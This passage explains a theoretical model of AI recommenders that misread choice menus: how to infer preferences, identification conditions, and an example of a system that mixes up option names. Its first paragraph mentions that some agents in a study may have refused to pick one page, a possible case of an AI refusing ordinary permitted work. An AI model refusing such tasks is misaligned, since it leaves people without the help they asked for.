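An agent may also misunderstand which options are available. In the Facebook study, Matz and colleagues dropped about 16% of the 50,000 pairs because at least one agent failed to name one of the two pages correctly. In some of these cases, the agent may have refused to pick just one page.

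*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this problem and no experiment. When a person presents a menu S, the AI system interprets it as a menu I(S), which may leave out some options and include others that aren't available. The system then recommends the option it ranks highest in I(S). The basic model restricts these mistakes in only one way: if a menu T contains every option in S, then I(T) contains every option in I(S).

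This is enough to infer some of the system's preferences. Suppose it recommends the blue car from {blue car, red car} and the train from {train, blue car, red car}. It must have considered the blue car in the first case, and therefore also in the second, so it prefers the train to the blue car. Kops and Tsakas prove that a system's recommendations fit the model exactly when the preferences inferred this way contain no cycles.

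A system could always recommend what the commuter would have chosen and still have different preferences from hers, because the recommendations may not reveal the whole preference ordering.

Kops and Tsakas show that the recommendations do reveal the whole ordering if I(T) contains I(S) only when T contains S. The system can then go wrong only by mixing up the names of the options, but this can still be serious. Suppose it shares the commuter's preference for the train, then the blue car, then the red car, but takes "train" to mean the blue car, "blue car" to mean the red car, and "red car" to mean the train. It will then recommend the train to someone choosing between the two cars. In all, it recommends something that isn't on the menu for four of the seven possible menus.

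To rule this out, they add the condition that interpreting an already interpreted menu changes nothing, which leaves only correct interpretations. They claim that a system meets all these conditions exactly when its recommendations pass a standard consistency test: if it recommends x when y is on the menu, it never recommends y when x is on the menu. As stated, the claim also needs the assumption that recommendations are always on the menu. Without it, a system that always recommends the train passes the test, even though it recommends the train when the commuter can choose only between the two cars.

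The model also shows that adding an option to a menu may not help someone who delegates the choice. If the system never detects that the train is available, adding the train to {blue car, red car} doesn't change its recommendation. The commuter gains an option by any of the usual measures, but she benefits only if she checks the menu herself.
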